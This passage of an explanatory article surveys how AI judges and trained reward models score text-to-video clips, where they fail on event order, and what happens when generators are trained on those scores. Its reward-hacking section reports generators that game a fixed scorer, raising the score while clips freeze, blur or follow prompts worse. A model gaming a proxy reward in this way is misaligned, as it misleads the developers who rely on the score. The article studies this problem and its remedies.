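Most of the automatic systems did worse as the videos got longer. The researchers sorted the pairs by length, divided them into 50 groups and correlated length with accuracy. When GPT-5 judged the order of events, the rank correlation was −0.49. Its average accuracy was 50%, so it presumably did better than chance on the shorter videos and worse than chance on the longest.

Accuracy falls with length, though unevenly. The supplement lists 80 combinations of automatic system and kind of damage. Accuracy falls significantly with length in 36 of them and rises significantly in 2, whereas chance alone would produce about two of each. For GPT-5, the decline is significant for order, contrast and resolution but not for the other seven kinds of damage. The paper calls the decline only a general tendency because the p-values, averaged over systems and kinds of damage, are above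 the usual threshold of 0.05, but averaging p-values is not a sound test. (A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if length made no difference.)

People's accuracy also fell significantly on longer videos for five of the ten kinds of damage, including removed clips and frozen motion, but not for changes in order. The cause may be that a smaller share of each longer video was damaged, more than length itself. The program usually damaged five clips, whether the video lasted a few minutes or three hours.

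### Short clips and the number of frames

Tests on short clips avoid the problem of length and let researchers vary how many frames a judge receives. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) started with clips from the generator Wan 2.2. They cut some clips into six segments and shuffled the segments so that none stayed in place. In others, they kept 8 to 12 frames and held each one until the next, which makes the motion stutter. For a third test, they changed one attribute in the prompt, generated a new clip, and scored it against the original prompt. They also compared Wan 2.2 with weaker generators.

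Each row of the table covers 1,000 pairs, and people judged 45 of them. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* introduced VideoReward, a scorer trained on human comparisons.

| Difference between the two clips | People | VideoReward | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments shuffled | 100% | 61% | 59% |
| Frames held, so that motion stutters | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| One attribute changed | 98% | 74% | 71% |
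| Second clip from a smaller generator | 98% | 78% | 86% |

Among the nine trained scorers in the study, VideoReward had the highest score on shuffled clips. GPT-4.1 received eight evenly spaced frames, enough to include at least one from every segment.

Giving the models more frames improved their accuracy on stuttering clips but generally not on shuffled ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy on stuttering clips was 19 points higher at its best setting than with four frames, but its accuracy on shuffled clips fell by nearly 7 points as it received more frames. VideoReward was the only one of eleven models to improve substantially on shuffled clips, reaching 66%. This fits the *SLVMEval* results, where frame sampling explained the score on frozen motion but not the score on order.

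The study also confirms that agreement with people on ordinary pairs doesn't reveal the weakness. Li and colleagues ranked the nine scorers by accuracy on shuffled clips and compared that ranking with the scorers' rankings on five published benchmarks. The rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and none was significant.

One limitation is that a shuffled clip jumps visibly at each join, so people can reject it without reading the prompt. The test shows that the scorers miss broken continuity, which is a simpler fault than two events in the wrong order in a smooth clip.

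Smaller open models do poorly at detecting swapped frames even when told to look for the fault. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) gave five such models series of four to eight stills from simulations, driving and diving. They swapped two neighbouring frames in some series and replaced a frame with random noise in others. The best models detected the noise almost every time, but no model scored above 57% on the swaps in any dataset, compared with 75 to 92% for people. The noise results rule out the explanation that the models ignored the pictures.

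A newer and stronger model did much better. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodingVBench*, used animations that GPT-6 Astra had produced by writing a program for each scene. Editing the program changes one thing and leaves the rest of the scene alone, without visible splices. They made ten pairs for each of five faults:

- a moving object misses its target
- the action freezes
- the camera moves across a frozen action
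- left and right change places
- the event or the camera movement runs backwards.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which received the prompt and eight frames with their times, scored all 50 damaged versions below the originals. VBench's own scores were often the same for both. The researchers also made ten pairs of videos that differed only in hue and satisfied the prompt either way, and Sol accepted both versions in nine of them. This control was needed because a judge that marked down anything that looked edited would also have scored all 50 damaged versions lower.

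The weakness older models showed on order may therefore be disappearing, but ten pairs per fault are too few to establish that. A judge that was right 74% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in twenty tries. The animations are also simpler than generated footage, and judging is easier when the intact version is there for comparison. When Sol judged single clips from the video generator MiniMax-H3, it accepted 12 of the 32 that people had marked as failing the prompt.

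### Changing the caption instead

Damaging a caption takes less work than damaging a video. Researchers leave the video unchanged and write a false description of it, for example one in which the lamp goes off before the girl stirs. Because the video has no splice that could reveal the answer, a judge has to compare the text with the video.

*VideoCon* (Bansal, Bitton and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used a language model to alter captions in seven ways. The model replaced objects, actions, attributes, counts or spatial relations, added a false detail, or reversed the order of events. A second model removed altered captions that were still true, such as those that replaced "mustang" with "car". People checked 500 altered captions and judged 91% valid.

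Models were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true caption scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%. Three video models scored between 53% and 57%. A model given only single frames reached 67%, so the video models made little use of having more than one frame. Training on such captions raised one of the video models from 57% to 85%. The gain was smaller on false captions written by people, from 67% to 78%. The writers were not told what to change. At most about a tenth of their captions reversed the order of events, and more than two thirds changed an object or an action.

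*VideoComp* (Kim, Piergiovanni and colleagues, 2025) used videos that contain several events and scored separately how well models detect a wrong order. Each model had to choose between a true and a false caption. Four models that compare embeddings chose the true one 51 to 53% of the time when the false one reordered the events, and 60 to 67% of the time when it replaced an action. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 70% and 84% of the time, but it had also written the false captions, which might have made them easier for it to recognise.

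A false caption may also be easy to spot without the video. People usually crack an egg before they stir it, so a model can reject the reverse order from general knowledge. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They rearranged the steps of cooking videos, so that someone might serve a dish before cooking it, and asked which step came first. Across 12 models, answers often followed the usual order in the text, even when the video was entirely black. An AI judge that works this way would pass a generated clip with its events in the wrong order as long as the prompt described a familiar routine.

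*Vinoground* (2024) removes this shortcut by pairing two videos with two captions, each true of only one video. A model has to choose the right caption for both videos, so one that always picks the more plausible caption gets no credit. *TimeBlind* (2026) also uses pairs of videos, with questions about timing. GPT-5 answered 77% of the individual questions correctly but told the two videos apart in only 46% of the pairs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and 48%, and people told the videos apart in 98% of the pairs. GPT-5 can evidently judge timing to some extent, despite its 50% on the long videos, but many of its correct answers seem to come from shortcuts.

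The question format also affects the result. In *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested one model on the same facts about the order of events in three formats. The model was right 64% of the time when asked which event came first, and 62% when asked which of two descriptions was correct. When it scored each description separately with a yes/no question, the true one scored higher only 52% of the time. It distinguished real events from invented ones more than 90% of the time in all three formats.

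To see why, they split the two scores for each video into a shared level b and a gap δ:

score of the true description = b + δ/2

score of the reordered description = b − δ/2.

The gap was often small or had the wrong sign, and the shared level varied about twice as much from video to video as the gap did. Suppose the gap is 1 for two videos, and the shared level is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The first video's false description then scores 3.5, which is higher than the 1.5 for the second video's true description, even though the model ordered both pairs correctly. Removing the shared level raised the AUC for order from 54% to 69%.

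An intact video and its damaged copy have nearly everything in common, so a judge's overall scoring level is the same for both and cancels out when they are compared. Clips that two generators make from the same prompt differ in faces, lighting and movement, and a judge may score one generator's clips higher overall for reasons unrelated to the prompt. A judge that always prefers the intact egg clip to its shuffled copy could therefore still prefer a clip in which the lamp goes off first, if it comes from the generator whose clips generally score higher.

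## Scorers trained on human ratings, and generators trained to please them

Developers can get a general vision-language model to judge videos by giving it instructions or by training it on human judgments. Training it produces a trained scorer, or reward model, which developers use to compare video generators and, increasingly, to improve them. When they use a scorer to improve a generator, the generator's training favours anything that raises the score, including things people don't want.

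### How developers build a scorer

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to build these scorers in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. Developers take a vision-language model and replace its final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a number. Alternatively, they keep that layer and use the probability of a word such as "yes" as the score. They then train the model on human judgments.

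If people have graded clips, the fitting is a regression. For a clip with an average grade of z and a predicted score of r, the loss is (r − z)², and training reduces the average loss over all clips. If people have compared clips in pairs, the loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

r_w is the score of the clip that people chose and r_l is the score of the other one.

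Suppose a half-trained scorer gives 1.2 to a clip of the egg prompt where the lamp goes off last and 0.4 to one where it goes off first. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the scorer in effect predicts a 69% chance that people prefer the first clip. If they do, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If they prefer the second, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the two scores is more than twice as strong.

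This is the Bradley–Terry model that arenas use, with e^r as a clip's strength. An arena estimates one strength for each generator, whereas a scorer can compute one for any clip, including clips that nobody has compared. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so if both clips in every training pair come from the same prompt, training doesn't determine how a score on the egg prompt compares with a score on "a dog runs".

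### VideoScore and VideoReward

VideoScore, from 2024, is an early example of regression. Its developers fitted a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to human grades on five criteria, using clips one to three seconds long, most of them from early generators. When *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* tested VideoScore on two-second clips from early generators, it picked the clip that people preferred in 72% of pairs. On four- to six-second clips from newer generators, it did so in 50%, no better than guessing. This drop may be one reason for its uneven results in the validation studies.

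The same paper introduced VideoReward in 2025. Its developers, several of them at Kuaishou, generated 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts with 12 generators and grouped them into 182,000 pairs. Professional annotators chose a winner or a tie in each pair, separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. They also graded each clip from 1 to 5, so the researchers could train one scorer on comparisons and another on grades from the same people. The two scorers were almost equally accurate on text alignment (71.6% and 71.0%), but the one trained on comparisons was much more accurate on motion (73.5% against 65.6%).

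The final version of VideoReward handles ties with the Rao–Kupper model, with θ fixed at 5. Two clips with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of a tie, and a clip must score about 1.6 higher than the other to have an even chance of winning. The plain comparison loss often gave quite different scores to clips that people considered equal.

VideoReward also computes its visual and motion scores before the prompt enters the model, so the prompt can't affect them. In scorers that produce all their scores at a single output point, the same clip could get a different visual-quality score when paired with a different prompt. VideoReward's text-alignment score still depends on both the prompt and the video, so visual quality could raise it.

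On 26,000 new pairs, leaving out ties, VideoReward's text-alignment score agreed with people 72.2% of the time. VisionReward, another trained scorer, reached 61.2%, and VideoScore 50.3%. The comparison favours VideoReward, because the researchers used the average of VideoScore's five scores and VisionReward's overall score, neither of which measures alignment alone. The test labels also follow the definition of alignment that the VideoReward team used for its training labels. Li and colleagues found that VideoReward was right 73% of the time on average across all eight kinds of pair in *IsoVRBench*, while people were right 96% of the time.

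### VisionReward and the scorers of 2026

A single score doesn't show why a clip got it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *VisionReward* by training a vision-language model to answer 64 yes/no questions about a clip. Instead of the plain share of "yes" answers, the score is a weighted sum,

R = Σ wᵢaᵢ,

where question i has the weight wᵢ and aᵢ again marks a "yes". Annotators answered the questions for 33,000 videos, about 3,000 of them real. The researchers then estimated the weights from 1,795 pairs of clips, using the comparison loss with R as the score, and set negative weights to zero. Anyone can therefore look up how much each answer contributes.

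Only four of the 64 questions concern the prompt. They ask whether the clip meets all of the prompt's requirements, most of them, some of them, or at least doesn't fail completely. A clip of the egg prompt that misses only the lamp would probably pass the last three, and so would one that misses only the colour of the apron. The score is therefore less specific about content than one might expect from 64 questions.

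In Xu and colleagues' own test of 1,000 pairs, VisionReward agreed with people 72.1% of the time and VideoScore 54.9%. The test clips came from the same three generators as the generated clips in VisionReward's training data, which probably helped it.

More recent work often gives alignment its own scorer. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), for example, scores alignment on five criteria, such as action and colour, and video quality separately on four. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) has separate scorers for text alignment and aesthetics, with one pair for video and another for still images. Both sets of scorers are meant for training generators, and a separate alignment score lets developers notice when clips look better but follow the prompt less closely.

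### Training a generator on the score

Generators first train on huge collections of web video, which teaches them what footage looks like but doesn't guarantee that they follow a complicated prompt. In *Video Generation Models*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey the later training stages meant to correct this. They warn that reliable human supervision of events over time is scarce and expensive, so developers use learned evaluators instead, which may introduce bias.

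One common method, direct preference optimisation, turns a scorer's preferences into training data:

1. The generator makes several clips from each prompt.
2. The scorer rates them, and a program selects pairs with a better and a worse clip.
3. The program adds noise to both clips and measures the generator's error in predicting how to undo it. Call these errors e_w for the better clip and e_l for the worse one. A frozen copy of the original generator has errors e_w⁰ and e_l⁰ on the same clips.
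4. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

L = −log σ((β/2)[(e_l − e_l⁰) − (e_w − e_w⁰)]).

This is the same comparison loss as before. It falls when the generator reconstructs the better clip more accurately than its original version does, or the worse clip less accurately. β controls how far the generator may move from its original version. Other methods use the scores during generation, for instance by making clips more likely if they score above their group's average.

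### What people saw after the training

The evidence that this training produces clips people judge as more faithful is fairly weak. *Stream-R1* (2026) trained its generator with a scorer that covers visual quality, motion and text alignment. Annotators compared its clips with those from an earlier system, Reward Forcing, without seeing the systems' names. On text alignment, Stream-R1 won 22 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 9, a win rate of 54% if a tie counts as half. With only 49 comparisons, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no improvement. The win rate on visual quality was 60%.

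How a study counts ties affects such figures. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had eight annotators judge text alignment on clips from 200 prompts, and defined its "decisive preference rate" as wins divided by wins plus losses. If a generator won 10 of 100 comparisons, lost 5 and tied 85, this rate would be 67%, although the annotators saw no difference in most pairs.

The gains look larger when a scorer measures them. After training on the average of VideoReward's three scores, Kuaishou's research generator got a higher text-alignment score than its original version on 68% of prompts in one test set and 73% in a harder one. VideoReward had also chosen the winners in the training pairs, so the training had optimised the generator for this test. The paper reports that a human study confirmed the improvement. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which also trains a video generator on a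 learned score, notes that VideoReward's ratings come from a learned evaluator and treats its own human study as the independent check.

To compare two scorers, Xu and colleagues trained the generator CogVideoX-2B once on VisionReward's preferences and once on VideoScore's, then had five annotators compare the resulting clips. The version trained with VisionReward had a 31.6% higher win rate. The annotators judged the clips as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether that version followed the prompts more closely.

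On VisionReward's own scale, training CogVideoX-2B with VisionReward made the clips more stable but lowered their motion score from 0.047 to 0.036. In a second experiment with a larger version of CogVideoX, ordinary preference optimisation raised the total score from 4.30 to 4.52 but lowered the score for alignment with the prompt from 1.73 to 1.70. When the researchers kept only pairs in which the better clip was at least as good on every dimension, the alignment score rose to 1.77. These changes are small and nobody checked them with human raters, but they show that a total score can rise while faithfulness to the prompt falls.

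### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but not the quality the score is supposed to measure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) gives a more practical definition, also for still images, in which scores rise while people judge the images worse.

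Training an image generator on a score has side effects that depend on what the score measures. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), training on scores for beauty or general preference tends to produce oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while training on scores for agreement with the prompt tends to deform objects. For example, a generator may distort letters because text-recognition software then scores them higher. Video generators may have the same faults, but these findings come from images.

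Even a fairly good scorer leaves room for this. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with people's judgments, about what the best recent evaluators reach on individual clips. If both follow a bell curve, clips that score two standard deviations above the mean will average only one above it in people's judgment. Picking high-scoring clips from an unchanged generator therefore still helps. But training changes the generator, which can lead it to make clips unlike any that people rated, where the correlation of 0.5 no longer applies. A metric that agrees with people on today's videos may therefore stop agreeing with them once developers train generators on it. Its scores also no longer fairly rank a generator trained on them against one that wasn't.

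*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* describes one version of the training that failed in this way. The researchers' first formula for β weakened the limit on how much training could change the generator at the noisiest steps of generation. The table shows how often VideoReward scored the trained generator's clips above the original's, so 50% means no change.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Text alignment |
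|---|---|---|---|
| β weaker at noisy steps | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| β constant | 91% | 81% | 68% |

After training, the first version scored higher on VideoReward's measures of visual and motion quality but followed prompts much worse than before. The paper also reports visual artifacts. The separate alignment score showed the decline in prompt following, but the training target could have hidden it because it averaged all three scores.

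The researchers warn that their remedy is incomplete. Too much training still damaged the generator badly, so they trained only a small set of added parameters. They also say VideoReward may still give high scores to videos that people find markedly worse, and suggest estimating its uncertainty as a possible safeguard.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) present a scorer in *CORE* that rates a clip midway through generation, while it is still noisy and compressed, which saves the computation needed to produce finished frames. They kept the scorer fixed while training the open generator Wan 2.1 to score well on it, and tracked the results over time with VBench on 72 clips.

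| Updates | Score from the fixed scorer | Clips with marked motion | Picture quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 49 of 72 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 39 of 72 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 20 of 72 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The score rose while the clips lost most of their movement. VBench's consistency score rose too, because a subject that hardly moves hardly changes. For the egg prompt, such a generator might show a girl holding a fork in a bowl without stirring. These training runs also included a term that kept the generator close to real footage. Without it, the score reached about 0.95 within some 20 updates, but the clips were blurred by update 15 and unusable by update 100.

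Su and colleagues found that the trained generator's clips no longer resembled the videos on which the scorer had trained. The scorer's internal representations of real and generated videos had separated almost completely, and the generated videos got uniformly high scores. Their scorer was unusually easy to exploit because it shares part of its network with the generator, so the collapse may not happen as fast with scorers like VideoReward that rate finished clips.

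### SoliReward's single-item labels

One remedy is to make the scorer harder to exploit. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had annotators pass or fail each clip on one criterion at a time instead of comparing clips. Five annotators who tried both methods agreed on 77% of the pass/fail labels and 55% of the comparisons. Much of that gap is due to chance agreement, which works out from the reported kappas to about 55% for pass/fail and 30% for comparisons. The kappas, which correct for chance, were 0.49 and 0.35, a smaller but still useful advantage for pass/fail.

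Any clip that passed should score higher than any clip that failed, even if they came from different prompts. Lian and colleagues therefore formed training pairs across prompts, which makes scores on different prompts comparable. They also trained on pairs of clips that both passed, with the loss

L = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Ordinary comparison training has no such penalty, so it can give a few passing clips extremely high scores because of some irrelevant feature, and a generator trained on the scores will then tend to reproduce that feature.

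The pairs of passing clips hardly changed the scorer's accuracy (78.3% against 77.6%). But the generator HunyuanVideo, trained on that scorer, reached 0.90 on VBench-2.0's score for how well it renders people, against 0.87 with the ordinary loss. Another change to the loss also left accuracy almost the same, but gave worse results after training. So agreement with people is not enough to tell which scorer will be better to train on.

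The results are less convincing for text alignment. SoliReward's scorer was right on 79% of pairs from the developers' own collection but only 60% of pairs from other generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0. On physics and deformed bodies, it did as well on the other generators' clips as on the developers' own. The alignment scorer seems to have learned something specific to its training clips, and training a generator further could also make its clips less like them.

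VideoReward's alignment score did no better than chance on either set (about 49%), though it had reached 72% in its developers' own test. VideoReward was trained only on pairs of videos made from the same prompt, so the drop would be unsurprising if Lian and colleagues' test pairs, like their training pairs, combined videos made from different prompts.

Training HunyuanVideo for alignment with VideoReward as the scorer raised its average VBench content score from 0.733 to 0.742. Using SoliReward instead raised it to 0.754. With SoliReward, the scores for spatial relations and for multiple objects rose by 5 to 7 points out of 100, but the score for overall consistency with the prompt fell slightly. Lian and colleagues measured these gains with automatic metrics, so the results don't show whether people would find the clips more faithful.

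### CoRe's changing scorer

Su and colleagues proposed a different remedy in September 2026, which keeps the scorer's training up to date with the generator. Their method, CoRe, alternates between two steps:

1. The scorer trains for ten updates on the generator's newest clips. It learns to score good real videos above these clips and also above poor real videos. Without the poor real videos, it could succeed merely by telling real footage from generated footage.
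2. The generator trains for one update. It gains nothing from scoring higher than a matching real video, so there is no reward for extreme scores. A second term keeps its clips close to real videos in the scorer's internal representation.

Updating the scorer did not by itself prevent the loss of motion seen with a fixed scorer. In a run without the limits in step 2, the share of clips with marked motion rose to 90% after 300 updates and then fell to 19% after 750.

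With the full method, VBench's content score rose from 80.1 to 82.2, and VBench-2.0's controllability score, which includes following instructions about motion and order, rose from 33.8 to 38.3. In the paper's main comparison of training methods, CoRe also averages 84.1 on six measures of visual quality, against 81.4 for the original generator. But the appendix, which is meant to list every run, has only two with the full method, and their averages work out at 81.0 and 81.4. By those figures, CoRe preserved overall visual quality but didn't improve it, and traded some of it for more motion.

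Su and colleagues used no human raters. This matters because, in their own experiments, VBench's consistency scores rose as the generator's clips froze. CoRe avoided this collapse, but whether people would see better agreement with the prompt remains untested.
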